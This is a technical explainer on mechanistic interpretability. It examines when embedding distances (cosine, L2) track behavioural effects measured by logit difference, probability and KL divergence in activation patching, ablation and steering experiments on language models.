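# Embedding distance as a measure of behavioural effect in mechanistic interpretability

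## What does it mean to use embedding distance as a stand-in for behaviour?

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how neural networks produce their outputs, including which internal parts carry which information and which parts drive a given behaviour. Much of the work on language models is experimental. A researcher changes something inside a model while it processes a prompt, lets the computation finish, and then needs to quantify the change's effect.

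Researchers can measure the effect of a change to a language model from its output, for example by checking whether the right answer became less likely or whether the model failed more test questions. They can also measure it inside the model. At every stage of its computation, the model holds a vector, a long list of numbers, for each piece of the text. This vector is called an activation, or an intermediate embedding. The distance between an activation with the change and the same activation without it is an embedding distance, and studies often treat it as if it showed the effect on behaviour.

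Embedding distance can shrink while the difference in a model's predictions grows. Scott, Pat and Liesaputra (2026), in *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs*, compared how three models process the same word in two contexts, such as a river bank and a bank that takes deposits. In all three, the word's two activations were furthest apart in the middle of the network and then moved partly back together, while the next-word predictions differed most at the end. Someone who measured only the distances late in the network would have concluded that the difference was fading.

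### One prompt through a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. Given the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in", a transformer first splits the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Ministral-3-8B, an open model from Mistral AI, splits "Eiffel" into the tokens E, iff and el. The transformer then looks up a starting vector for each token. In Llama 2 7B, which interpretability researchers often use, this vector has 4,096 entries.

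The vectors pass through a stack of layers, 32 of them in Llama 2 7B. Each layer has two parts. Attention brings in information from other tokens, though only from earlier ones, so the vector at "is" can draw on "Tower" but not on "in". The multilayer perceptron, or MLP, works on each token's vector separately. Neither part replaces the vector. Each computes an update and adds it on. For a model in which both parts start from the same input, Nishikawa, Suzuki and Tagawa (2026), in *Depth-Wise Inference Dynamics in Transformers*, write the step from layer $l$ to the next as

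$$H^{(l+1)} = H^{(l)} + A^{(l)}(H^{(l)}) + M^{(l)}(H^{(l)})$$

where $H$ holds the vectors of all the tokens, $A$ is the attention update and $M$ the MLP update. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, called this running total the residual stream. They noted that many people simply call its vectors "the embedding", a usage that survives in the phrase "embedding distance".

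If someone adds a vector $v$ to the residual stream at layer 10, the activation at layer 20 changes by $v$ plus any changes in what layers 11 to 20 contribute. Those contributions change because the layers now compute their updates from an altered input, through non-linear functions, as *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear* explains in detail. The size of a change at one layer therefore does not determine its size at another.

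After the last layer the model rescales the final vector (the final normalisation) and multiplies it by the unembedding, a matrix with one row for every token in the vocabulary. Each row gives one token a score, its logit. If $\tilde{h}$ is the rescaled vector and $w_{\text{Paris}}$ the row for "Paris", then

$$\text{logit}_{\text{Paris}} = \tilde{h} \cdot w_{\text{Paris}}, \qquad p_{\text{Paris}} = \frac{e^{\text{logit}_{\text{Paris}}}}{\sum_u e^{\text{logit}_u}}$$

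The second formula, the softmax, turns the scores of all tokens $u$ into probabilities that add up to one. The model predicts the next token from the vector at "in", the last token of the prompt.

The logit lens applies these last two steps early, to the activation at a middle layer, to see which token would rank first. *Sparse Readout Prism* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) does this for Ministral-3-8B on a slightly longer version of the prompt, "The Eiffel Tower is located in". At the token "in", the top candidate is "city" at layer 20. "Paris" becomes the top candidate at layer 23 and remains so in every later layer except one near the end, where "the" ranks first.

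### Patching, ablation and steering

Activation patching copies an activation from one run of the model into another. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, describe the usual procedure, which uses two prompts that differ in one fact. In the clean run, the model processes "The Eiffel Tower is in", which leads to "Paris", and the researcher saves its activations. In the corrupted run, it processes "The Colosseum is in", which leads to "Rome". The patched run repeats the Colosseum prompt, but the researcher replaces the activation at one layer and one token position with the saved Eiffel Tower activation. If the answer moves towards "Paris", that activation was enough to restore the clean behaviour. In *PatchLens*, Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026) flip the prediction from Rome to Paris by moving the layer-20 activation at "Tower" into a Colosseum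 prompt. Copying in the other direction, from corrupted to clean, tests whether the activation was necessary. The two tests can give different answers, because if either of two components can produce the behaviour alone, corrupting just one leaves the output unchanged.

Ablation needs no second prompt, because the researcher removes a component's contribution by setting it to zero or to its average over a dataset. Heimersheim and Nanda find the average slightly more principled, since zero has no special meaning in the network. Both versions are less selective than patching because they remove all the information the component carried (the language of the sentence, the fact that a place name should come next, the identity of the landmark). They also tend to push the model further from its normal activations.

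Steering adds a fixed vector $v$ to a model's activations $h$ as it runs, giving $h + \alpha v$, where $\alpha$ sets the strength. Johnson, Huo and Li (2026), in *Temperature-driven inversion and nonlinear dynamics in ChatGPT-like AIs*, built such a vector for Llama-3.1-70B by taking the average activation over its most repetitive texts and subtracting the average over its least repetitive texts. Adding the vector made the model repeat itself more. At the strongest setting, with the usual randomness in word choice, the share of four-word sequences that were repeats rose by about 25 percentage points.

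### Cosine distance and L2 distance

Two distances account for most of the literature. For activations $a$ and $b$,

$$d_{\cos}(a,b) = 1 - \frac{a \cdot b}{\|a\|\,\|b\|}, \qquad d_{L2}(a,b) = \|a-b\| = \sqrt{\sum_i (a_i - b_i)^2}$$

where $\|a\|$ is the length of $a$. Cosine distance depends only on the angle between the vectors. It is 0 when they point the same way, 1 when they are at right angles and 2 when they are opposite. Many papers report cosine similarity instead, which is one minus this distance. L2 distance, also called Euclidean distance, is the ordinary straight-line gap.

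Cosine distance and L2 distance can rank the same two changes in opposite order. For example, the vector (3, 4) has length 5. Doubling it gives (6, 8), which has the same direction, so the cosine distance between them is 0, but the L2 distance is 5. Swapping the entries of (3, 4) instead gives (4, 3), which is at a cosine distance of 0.04 from the original and an L2 distance of about 1.4.

When the two vectors have the same length, L2 and cosine distance always give the same order, because $d_{L2} = \|a\|\sqrt{2\,d_{\cos}}$. They can order interventions differently when an intervention changes length as well as direction, or when someone compares layers whose activations have very different lengths. Because lengths differ between layers, some studies divide the L2 distance by the length of the original activation and report a relative distance.

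### Where the measurement takes place

The intervention site is the layer, component and token position at which a researcher changes an activation. The measurement site is where they measure the effect, and it can be different. Three quantities are easy to confuse. The distance at the intervention site measures the size of the change, the distance at a later layer measures how much the change affects activations there, and the change at the output measures its effect on what the model does.

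Zhou, Shah and colleagues (2026) report all three for one intervention in *Hard or Just Unreached?*. They gave the small model Qwen-2.5-3B a hundred school mathematics problems and, at layer 26, replaced the activation of the last prompt token with a random vector of the same length. The cosine distance there was 0.999, meaning the two vectors were almost at right angles, and the L2 distance was 121.8. By the final layer, nine layers later, the L2 distance had grown to 466.7. (Both figures exclude four problems in which the distance became extremely large.) The model's ordinary activations also grow over those layers, from a length of about 86 to about 309, so the L2 distance rose only from roughly 1.4 to roughly 1.5 times the normal length.

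Neither distance indicates how many problems the model still got right. The unmodified model solved 843 of 1,000. Of those, it failed only 24 under both the random replacement and a second replacement that set the activation to zero. This count excludes problems it failed under just one of the two.

Published studies use a mix of these sites. *Inside the LLM Word Factory* (Busigin and Pinter, 2026) patches activations at layer 1 and measures the effect by cosine similarity at layer 30. *ScopeSAE* (2026), a method for finding interpretable features inside a model, holds a feature at a fixed value and compares final-layer activations before and after, treating a similarity near 1 as a sign that the intervention had few side effects. It also reports how often the model's top-ranked token stays the same. This second figure is needed because a high similarity shows that the vector as a whole barely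 moved, but a small movement can still change the top token.

Whether an internal measurement seems to track behaviour can depend on where it is taken. In the steering experiments of Johnson and colleagues, the change in repetition correlated at 0.842 with the activation's shift along the repetition direction at later tokens, but at only 0.199 with the immediate shift. Both shifts are changes in position along one chosen direction, not distances. Part of the difference between the correlations probably comes from the experimental design, because most of the steering directions were at right angles to the repetition direction and so could produce little immediate shift along it, whatever their later effects.

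### Why researchers use distances anyway

Embedding distance is attractive mainly because it takes less compute than measuring behaviour directly. *Rethinking Layer Relevance in Large Language Models Beyond Cosine Similarity* (Hinostroza, Toro Icarte et al., 2026) attributes the popularity of cosine similarity to its "computational efficiency and intuitive appeal". For instance, researchers can score how much each layer matters by the cosine distance between its input and output, and one pass over a dataset gives this distance for every layer. Measuring the loss of accuracy instead requires deleting the layers one at a time and repeating the whole test for each.

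Embedding distance also doesn't require an answer token. Reporting that a patch moved the model from "Rome" towards "Paris" requires choosing those two words beforehand, which is easy for landmarks and hard for a prompt such as "The best thing about my job is". KL divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are, has the same advantage because it compares the model's predictions across the entire vocabulary.

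KL divergence requires a prediction, and the model makes its actual prediction only after the last layer, whereas a distance can be computed at every layer. The logit lens and similar methods extract provisional predictions from the middle layers, but they introduce a new source of error. Some of these lenses first have to learn, from a body of text, how to convert a middle-layer activation into a prediction. He et al. fitted one type of lens on English text and again on Chinese text, and at one layer of Ministral-3-8B the two versions gave different top tokens on every prompt. An L2 or cosine distance between two activations requires no such fitting.

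### Three demands on a proxy

A researcher applies a set of interventions to a model and measures embedding distance at a stated site, but cares about a particular effect on the output. How much the distance reveals about that effect depends on what the researcher uses it for.

The strongest requirement is that the distance gives the size of the effect. The two need not be proportional, as long as a known rule converts distance into effect. In *On the Geometric Structure of Layer Updates in Deep Language Models*, Yoo (2026) replaced a layer's output with an approximation and compared the relative L2 error at that site with the KL divergence at the model's output. From the low-error cases to the high-error cases, the average error rose about 3.4 times and the average divergence about 12 times. Treating the distance as proportional to the effect would have badly understated this difference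 in divergence, although a nonlinear conversion rule might still have worked.

A weaker requirement is that interventions with larger distances also have larger effects. The usual test is Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two orderings match perfectly and about 0 when they are unrelated. Yoo's average correlations are between 0.80 and 0.91 for four Pythia models, which is good enough for many purposes, but the figure for DistilGPT2 is 0.32. Even when the overall correlation is high, the ranking can be poor within a subset of cases. In the comparison by error level, the correlation was 0.82 overall but 0.06 among the high-error cases, so the distance could separate large errors from small ones but was almost useless for ranking the large ones.

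At a minimum, embedding distance should distinguish interventions that change a model's behaviour from those that don't. A distance that ranks every intervention correctly will also do this, given the right cut-off. The output needs a cut-off too, because almost every intervention changes the probabilities at least slightly. Nishikawa and colleagues suppress the attention updates from a chosen layer onwards and count a token's prediction as unchanged if the difference between the output distributions with and without this suppression stays below an explicit tolerance $\varepsilon$. They describe $\varepsilon$ as a choice of measurement, not a property of the model, and do not require the activations to stay close. How strict a given tolerance is depends on which output quantity it applies to.

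## What do logit difference, probability and KL divergence each measure?

Researchers have several ways to reduce a model's next-token logits to a single number. Suppose someone patches an Eiffel Tower activation into the prompt "The Colosseum is in" and wants to know how far the answer moved from "Rome" towards "Paris". The same patch can look decisive or almost irrelevant depending on which number they choose.

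### The common output metrics

The logit difference is the logit of one answer minus the logit of a competing answer:

$$\text{LD} = \text{logit}_{\text{Paris}} - \text{logit}_{\text{Rome}} = \log \frac{p_{\text{Paris}}}{p_{\text{Rome}}}$$

The logit difference between "Paris" and "Rome" equals the natural log of the ratio of their probabilities, because the softmax divides both exponentiated logits by the same sum, which cancels in the ratio. At a logit difference of 0 the two answers are equally likely, and at 2 "Paris" is about 7.4 times as likely as "Rome". The logit difference carries no information about any other token.

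The probability and log-probability of "Paris" also depend on the logits of the other tokens. "Paris" can become more probable because its own logit rose or the logits of other likely tokens fell. Rank is the position of "Paris" in a list of all tokens sorted by logit, and accuracy is the share of prompts on which the right answer ranks first.

KL divergence compares entire distributions. If $P$ holds the next-token probabilities without an intervention and $Q$ holds them with it, then

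$$D_{\text{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_u P(u) \log \frac{P(u)}{Q(u)}$$

where the sum runs over every token $u$. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise.

Patching studies usually rescale the logit difference so that the corrupted run scores 0 and the clean run scores 1:

$$R = \frac{\text{LD}_{\text{patched}} - \text{LD}_{\text{corrupted}}}{\text{LD}_{\text{clean}} - \text{LD}_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

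With a clean value of 5, a corrupted value of −3 and a patched value of 1, the patch restores half of the gap. This ratio becomes unstable when the clean and corrupted values are close, because its denominator is the difference between them. *LLMs are Bayesian, In Expectation, Not in Realization* (2025) drops such pairs to avoid this, which left 229 of 256 in one task.

### One change in logits, several sizes of effect

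With only two possible answers, the probability of the first is $1/(1+e^{-\text{LD}})$, where LD is the logit difference. The table shows three interventions that each raise the logit difference by 2. The KL column gives the KL divergence between the distributions before and after each intervention.

| Logit difference | Probability | Gain in probability | Gain in log-probability | KL divergence | Top answer |
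|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −4 to −2 | 0.018 to 0.119 | 0.101 | 1.89 | 0.07 | same |
| −1 to +1 | 0.269 to 0.731 | 0.462 | 1.00 | 0.46 | changes |
| +4 to +6 | 0.982 to 0.998 | 0.016 | 0.02 | 0.02 | same |

Probability is most sensitive when the two answers are almost equally likely, so the middle intervention raises it more than four times as much as the first. Log-probability is most sensitive when the answer is still unlikely and hardly changes once the answer is close to certain. Accuracy changes only when the logit difference crosses zero.

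Heimersheim and Nanda show the same pattern in a patching experiment on GPT-2 medium with the prompt "The Eiffel tower is located in the city of". The rank of the correct answer jumped at about layer 15, and its probability jumped at about layer 17, where the logit difference rose only modestly. A researcher looking for the layer that determines the answer could pick layer 15 or layer 17, depending on the metric.

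### How the metric changed findings about GPT-2

Zhang and Nanda (2023) made the first systematic comparison of these metrics in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*. They revisited an influential claim by Meng and colleagues that a model recalls facts mainly at the last token of the subject, such as the end of "The Eiffel Tower". Using GPT-2 XL and 145 pairs of factual prompts, they restored clean MLP outputs in the corrupted run, five adjacent layers at a time, at every token position. They added up the effects over all layers and divided the total for the last subject token by the total for the middle subject tokens.

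When they corrupted prompts by swapping one subject for another, this ratio was 4.33 by probability and 1.22 by logit difference. When they instead added Gaussian noise to the subject's starting vectors, it was 1.74 by probability and 0.77 by logit difference, so the middle tokens had the larger total by logit difference. The last subject token therefore looked dominant or unremarkable depending on the metric. For each type of corruption, both ratios came from the same patched runs, so the embedding distances were also the same for both metrics.

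Probability can also hide components that suppress the right answer. Zhang and Nanda found this in indirect object identification (IOI), a task in which the model completes sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to" with "Mary". In GPT-2 small, Wang and colleagues had already mapped a circuit for the task, a set of attention heads that together produce the behaviour. Attention heads are the units that work in parallel inside each attention layer. Two of the heads in the circuit, 10.7 and 11.10, suppress the right name.

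In the corrupted run, the correct name had an average probability of only 0.03. Since a probability cannot fall below zero, no patch could lower that average by more than 0.03. Zhang and Nanda counted a head as detected if its effect was more than two standard deviations from the mean, which for a harmful head meant a drop of at least 0.027. Head 11.10 caused a drop of 0.022, so they missed it. When they used a harsher corruption that replaced all the names, the starting probability fell to 0.0005 and they detected neither harmful head using probability. They still detected both using logit difference, which has no lower bound.

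*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports that no single combination of patching method and metric recovers the full known IOI circuit, and that different combinations detect different subsets of its heads.

### The case for the logit difference

Heimersheim and Nanda recommend computing several metrics, since this costs little once the model has run, and trusting the logit difference most when they disagree. Their main reason is that components act by adding to the residual stream and, apart from the final normalisation, the logit difference is a linear function of that stream. A head that always lowers the logit of a repeated name by 1 therefore always adds 1 to the logit difference in favour of the other name. Its effect on probability depends on what the rest of the model has already contributed. (Near-linearity also makes the logit difference convenient to estimate from gradients.)

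The logit difference is also specific. In the IOI task, some heads may raise the logits of all names because the sentence calls for a name. Such a head makes "Mary" more probable but doesn't favour it over "John", so subtracting one logit from the other removes the head's contribution. Finally, the logit difference is continuous, so it registers a component that supplies part of an answer without changing which token ranks first. Heimersheim and Nanda consider accuracy and rank better suited to confirming a finished hypothesis by checking whether the model still gets the answer right.

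The logit difference can improve even when a patch only damages the model, which matters for any comparison with embedding distance. In the corrupted run the model strongly favours the wrong answer, so a damaging patch will lower that answer's logit and appear to help. Suppose the clean and corrupted runs have logit differences of 5 and −5, and a patch does so much damage that "Paris" and "Rome" have equal logits. The normalised score is then 0.5, although the patch restored no knowledge of the Eiffel Tower. Heimersheim and Nanda advise checking each answer's logit or log-probability separately.

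In addition to logits, *Beyond Patching* (2026) reports the difference between the two answers' probabilities, on the grounds that it always lies between −1 and 1 and is easier to compare across prompts. It uses a related measure for tasks in which many tokens are correct. For example, if a prompt describes a war that began in 1732 and ends with "to the year 17", any two-digit token above 32 is correct, so the metric sums the probabilities of all the valid endings and subtracts those of the invalid ones.

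A logit difference also depends on which answers are used for comparison. Poonia and Jain (2025), in *Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching*, told Llama 3.2 1B to answer multiple-choice questions as a "good student", an "Asian student" and so on. They measured how much a patch raised the correct option's logit relative to the average logit of all four options. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) takes the logit of the model's original choice and subtracts the average logit of the nine alternatives. With four options, including the correct one in the average multiplies the score by three quarters, so the two conventions rank patches identically but give scores of different sizes. Comparing with a single alternative instead can change the ranking.

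### What KL divergence adds and loses

KL divergence needs no answer token, and it also takes harmful components into account. When judged by logit difference, a circuit can reach full performance with only half of the helpful heads if it also leaves out all the harmful ones, because the two omissions cancel. KL divergence penalises both kinds of departure from the original model, and Heimersheim and Nanda report that Conmy and colleagues proposed it for this reason.

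KL divergence does not show whether a change favours the right answer. With a value of 0.2, the right answer could have become more likely, become less likely, or stayed equally likely. Zhang and Nanda recover part of this information by measuring divergence from the clean run before and after a patch, which shows whether the patch brought the output closer to the clean one. This comparison still does not identify which tokens account for the change.

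KL divergence also counts changes that have nothing to do with the task. Suppose a model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.4, "Rome" 0.1 and "the" 0.5, and an intervention changes these to 0.64, 0.16 and 0.2. "Paris" is four times as likely as "Rome" before and after, so their logit difference does not change. But the KL divergence is 0.22, and the top token changes from "the" to "Paris". Whether the intervention had an effect depends on whether the researcher is studying the choice of city or the next word.

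Rounding error makes very small KL values unreliable. If two distributions differ by a small relative amount $\delta$, their KL divergence is usually around $\delta^2$, but standard software computes it by adding and subtracting much larger terms, so the rounding error can be larger than the result. Yang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *The KL Divergence Is Never Negative, Except in PyTorch*, tested the formulas in PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library. For single-variable distributions in ordinary parameter ranges, more than 85% of results in 32-bit arithmetic were off by at least 1% when the true divergence was near $10^{-7}$. In 16-bit arithmetic, similar errors begin near $10^{-3}$. The errors affected between 19% and 59% of the scores for connections in GPT-2 circuits and almost vanished with corrected code. This matters particularly when testing whether a small embedding distance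 goes with a small effect, because the measured effect may then be mostly noise. For language models, Yang and colleagues compute the divergence directly from the logits, since rounding the probabilities first introduces an error that no later step can remove.

### Averages can hide individual answers

Researchers usually average the logit difference or KL divergence over many prompts. Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, checked how well a good average reflects individual answers. They kept only the published IOI circuit in GPT-2 small, replaced the output of each head outside it with that head's average, and compared the circuit's answers with the full model's. The circuit recovered 0.956 of the model's performance, measured by normalised logit difference. It gave the same answer as the model on 99.5% of the prompts the model got right, but on only 15.2%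 of those the model got wrong.

Errors are rare on this task (225 in one test set of 26,000 prompts), so they barely affect an average. Circuits found automatically by minimising KL divergence did only somewhat better at best, reproducing between 11.4% and 41.7% of the errors. This may be partly because errors tend to have narrow margins, which any small disturbance can reverse. When Zhang and colleagues compared right and wrong answers with equally narrow margins, the gap shrank in several multiple-choice settings but persisted in every IOI circuit they tested.

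### Answers longer than one token

Most of these metrics assume that the answer is a single token, but many answers are longer. Researchers handled these longer answers in different ways in 2025 and 2026.

The simplest way to score an answer with several tokens is to score only the first. *Reason to Rote* (2025) does this for an arithmetic task, after finding by patching that the last prompt token, where the model predicts the first digit, mattered most. This method fails when competing answers start with the same token. For example, Qwen-2.5 splits numbers into digits, so 40 and 45 both start with the token 4, and the first-token logit difference between them is always zero.

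Niu, Zhu and Che (2026), in *Inside VLM Chart Reading*, faced this problem when they studied how two models that process images read values off bar charts. They score a complete answer $a$ with $T$ tokens by adding up its log-probabilities:

$$S(a) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log P(a_t \mid \text{chart, question, } a_1, \dots, a_{t-1})$$

At each step they supply the earlier tokens of the answer themselves, whatever the model would have written, which is called teacher forcing. They then use the score of the original answer minus the score of the alternative in place of the logit difference, and normalise it between the original and altered charts in the usual way. In one experiment they changed a bar's height and patched in image activations from the original chart. Patching the region around the bar's top restored 0.78 of the gap in Qwen2.5-VL and 0.94 in InternVL3.5, while patching the unchanged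 body of the bar restored 0.33 and 0.49.

KL divergence extends to longer answers in two ways, which Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, sets out. Next-token patching feeds the model the correct answer one token at a time and adds up the KL divergences at each step. Joint-token patching compares the probabilities of entire sequences. For a two-token answer to a prompt $p$, it equals

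$$D_{\text{KL}}\big(P[t_1|p]\,\|\,Q[t_1|p]\big) + \mathbb{E}_{t_1 \sim P}\Big[D_{\text{KL}}\big(P[t_2|p,t_1]\,\|\,Q[t_2|p,t_1]\big)\Big]$$

where $P$ is the original model and $Q$ the modified one. The second term averages over every first token that the original model might produce, not just the correct one. With longer answers the number of possible beginnings grows so quickly that researchers have to approximate, and Sun uses the next-token version for experiments on addition.

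Researchers can also let the model generate its own text. *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States* (2026) takes an activation from a run in which the model reasons step by step, patches it into a run on the same question in which the model answers directly, and checks whether the final answer is correct. This method comes closest to what a user would see. Unlike teacher forcing, it lets an early mistake affect the rest of the text. But it scores each run only as right or wrong, so it doesn't detect the effect of a patch that moves the model most of the way to the right answer.

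### The effect of a component depends on the rest of the model

Even with the metric fixed, a component may not have one effect, because patching from clean to corrupted (denoising) and from corrupted to clean (noising) can give different results. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, derive the difference exactly. Let $Y(r, m)$ be the output metric when the model runs on prompt $r$ and the component has the activation it would have on prompt $m$, with $c$ for clean and $x$ for corrupted. Then

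$$\underbrace{Y(c,c) - Y(c,x)}_{\text{noising effect}} = \underbrace{Y(x,c) - Y(x,x)}_{\text{denoising effect}} + \text{INT}$$

The last term, the interaction effect, measures how much the component's contribution depends on what the rest of the model is doing. Noising therefore gives a mixture of the two.

Denoising and noising can give very different effects for the same head. In the IOI circuit, head 9.9 copies the right name to the output. Denoising it raises the logit difference by 2.575, the largest effect of all 144 heads in GPT-2 small. Noising it lowers the logit difference by only 0.294, the twelfth largest effect. The interaction is −2.281 because the head contributes much less when the rest of the model runs on the clean prompt. Head 3.0, which helps detect that a name has occurred twice, has a denoising effect of 0.000 and a noising effect of 0.544, because its signal is useful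 only when other heads can use it. Choosing the denoising effect to avoid interactions would therefore miss this head.

Across all heads, the rank correlation between the two effects was 0.996 on a grammar task whose clean and corrupted prompts differed by one word. It was 0.509 on the IOI task when the corrupted prompts had entirely different names, and 0.15 in GPT-2 medium. The effects of single heads also do not add up to the effect of a group. Patching all 144 heads in GPT-2 small lowered the logit difference by 3.68, while patching only the circuit's 26 heads lowered it by 4.75.

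Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that the interaction is at most the product of three quantities: the L2 distance between the component's clean and corrupted outputs, the corresponding distance for the signals that bypass it, and the maximum curvature of the output metric as a function of the residual stream. If the curvature is moderate, small distances therefore imply a small interaction. The interaction can also be small when the distances are large, because it is zero wherever the metric responds linearly.

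The measured interaction between a component and the rest of the model depends partly on the metric. Suppose there are only two possible answers, the corrupted run has a logit difference of −4, and the component and the rest of the model each add 2 when restored to their clean values. In logit difference, the component's effect is 2 whether the rest of the model is corrupted or clean, so the interaction is zero. In probability, its effect is 0.101 when the rest of the model is corrupted and 0.381 when it is clean. The difference of 0.28 is an interaction that comes entirely from converting logits to probabilities.

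### One distance cannot match every effect

"Behavioural effect" can therefore mean several quantities, and an embedding distance can track one but not another. The three interventions in the table above change the logit difference by the same amount, but the change from −1 to +1 is the largest in probability and the change from −4 to −2 is the largest in log-probability. Any distance puts the three in a single order, so it can agree with at most one of these metrics. For example, Yoo's high rank correlations for the Pythia models are between distance and KL divergence. They do not establish that distance would rank the same changes correctly by accuracy or by the logit difference between two answers.

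Embedding distance also does not distinguish noising from denoising. Noising head 9.9 replaces its clean output with its corrupted output, and denoising does the reverse, so the cosine or L2 distance between the two outputs is the same in both experiments. However, the effect on the logit difference is almost nine times as large in one experiment as in the other.

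## Why can a small distance go with a large effect, and a large distance with none?

Embedding distance can fail to match the size of a behavioural effect even after a researcher has chosen one output metric and one type of intervention. A model with three numbers in each activation and two possible answers can illustrate why, and its figures are simple enough to check by hand.

### An example with three numbers

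Suppose a model has to choose between two tokens, A and B, and its final activation is $h = (10, 1, 0)$. The unembedding row for A is $w_A = (0, 1, 0)$ and the row for B is $w_B = (0, -1, 0)$, so only the second entry of the activation affects the choice. The logits are 1 for A and −1 for B, and their difference of 2 gives A a probability of 0.88.

The table shows three ways to change this activation. The last two columns add a final normalisation step.

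| Final activation | Cosine distance | L2 distance | Logit difference | P(A) | Logit difference, normalised | P(A), normalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (10, 1, 0), unchanged | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0.88 | 2 | 0.88 |
| (10, −1, 0) | 0.02 | 2 | −2 | 0.12 | −2 | 0.12 |
| (10, 1, 10) | 0.29 | 10 | 2 | 0.88 | 1.42 | 0.81 |
| (20, 2, 0) | 0 | 10.05 | 4 | 0.98 | 2 | 0.88 |

Without normalisation, changing the activation to (10, −1, 0) reverses the answer at a cosine distance of only 0.02. The change to (10, 1, 10) has no effect, even though its cosine distance is about fifteen times as large. Doubling the activation doubles the logit difference at a cosine distance of 0. L2 distance doesn't track these effects either, since it is smallest for the change that reverses the answer and almost equal for the other two, only one of which has any effect.

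A little algebra shows what the distances leave out. If $\delta$ is the change to the activation, the logit difference changes by

$$\Delta \text{LD} = (w_A - w_B)\cdot\delta = \|w_A - w_B\|\,\|\delta\|\cos\theta$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between $\delta$ and $w_A - w_B$. L2 distance is the factor $\|\delta\|$. It sets an upper limit on the effect, which here is twice the distance, but the actual effect also depends on $\theta$. Reversing the sign of the second entry reaches the limit: a change of length 2 moves the logit difference by 4. Adding 10 to the third entry could have moved it by 20, but $\theta$ is a right angle, so it moves by 0. Cosine distance doesn't contain $\theta$ either. It depends on the angle between the old and new activations, not on the angle between the change and the direction that separates the two tokens.

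For the final normalisation, Llama and Qwen models use RMS normalisation, which divides each entry by the root mean square of all $d$ entries and multiplies it by a learned gain $g_i$:

$$\tilde{h}_i = g_i\,\frac{h_i}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_j h_j^2}}$$

Every gain in the table is 5.8, which keeps the original logit difference at 2. Doubling the activation now has no effect, because the root mean square doubles too. But the third entry now matters, even though neither token's row contains it, because it raises the root mean square from 5.8 to 8.2, which shrinks the logit difference by 29%.

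That figure matches the cosine distance of 0.29 because, when the added vector is at right angles to $h$ and has no direct effect on the logits, normalisation multiplies the logit difference by exactly the cosine similarity. For this family of changes, cosine distance measures the effect exactly. A researcher who tested it only on such changes would conclude that it works, and would then misjudge the sign reversal.

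### Directions that later layers do not read

A later layer reads a direction if its output depends on the activation's component along that direction. Changes that nothing downstream reads make up the behavioural null-space. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, define it for a function $\psi$ and a set of activations $X$ as

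$$\mathcal{N}(\psi, X) = \{v : \psi(x+v) = \psi(x) \text{ for every } x \in X\}$$

$\psi$ is usually everything the model computes from the intervention site to the output. In the example without normalisation, the null-space contains every vector whose second entry is 0, whatever its length.

Normalisation makes the null-space smaller but does not empty it. Adding (−2, 0, 6) to (10, 1, 0) gives (8, 1, 6), which has the same length and the same second entry, so the output does not change. The cosine distance is 0.20, ten times the distance for the change that reverses the answer. Adding the same vector to (0, 1, 10) gives (−2, 1, 16), which is longer than before, so the logit difference shrinks. A change can be null for some activations and not for others, so the definition has to name a set $X$.

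GPT-2 has an exact null direction at every layer, because adding the same number to every entry of the residual stream does not affect the output. Layer normalisation subtracts the mean of the entries before attention, the MLPs and the unembedding receive them, which removes the added number. In GPT-2 small, adding 1,000 to every entry moves an activation an L2 distance of about 27,700 but changes the output only by rounding error.

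Other exact null directions are probably rare at the final activation. GPT-2 has about 50,000 tokens but only 768 to 1,600 entries per activation, depending on model size. When tokens so outnumber entries, Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, expect the unembedding rows to span every direction. Any change that survives normalisation then alters the logit difference between some pair of tokens, but the model may give those tokens almost no probability. In practice, researchers therefore need a tolerance, like the $\varepsilon$ that Nishikawa and colleagues set, to decide which changes count as null.

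Changes that have no effect need not lie along a straight line. Grant and colleagues consider a component that affects later layers only through its sign. Raising it from 0.1 to 10 has no effect, but lowering it from 0.1 to −0.1 can change the answer. The first change has the larger L2 distance, so ranking by distance would put the two in the wrong order.

A harmful change to an activation can appear to have no effect when it is tested on a limited set of prompts. Grant and colleagues built a small network in which an intervention switches the answer from class B to class A. The intervention also activates a unit that is inactive for all natural inputs of class A, and this unit adds to the score of a third class, C. The answer remains A as long as a number supplied by the context stays below 0.75. Between 0.75 and 1, the answer becomes C, which no natural activation would produce in that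 range. The activation changes by the same distance in both contexts, so the distance can't be used to predict whether the answer will be A or C.

An experiment on translation shows how much direction matters when the L2 distance is fixed. In *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation*, Nguyen, Buntine and colleagues (2026) subtracted a model's activations on 150 affirmative sentences from its activations on the same sentences with "not", and averaged the differences to obtain a negation vector. They then added a multiple of this vector to the model's activations while it translated other sentences. In Qwen3.5-9B, this negated the translations of 98% of affirmative English sentences, while random vectors of the same length negated none. The random vectors may still have changed the translations in other ways, because Nguyen and colleagues counted only negations that kept the rest of the meaning.

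### Vector length before the last layer

Cosine distance ignores the length of an activation. This is harmless at the final activation of a model with RMS normalisation, because the normalisation also discards length, but earlier in the network length can matter a great deal.

Suppose someone doubles an activation $h$ just before the last layer. That layer receives a normalised copy of its input, so it computes the same update $u$, and the final activation becomes $2h + u$ instead of $h + u$. The final normalisation removes the overall length, which makes $2h + u$ equivalent to $h + u/2$, so doubling the activation halves the influence of the update.

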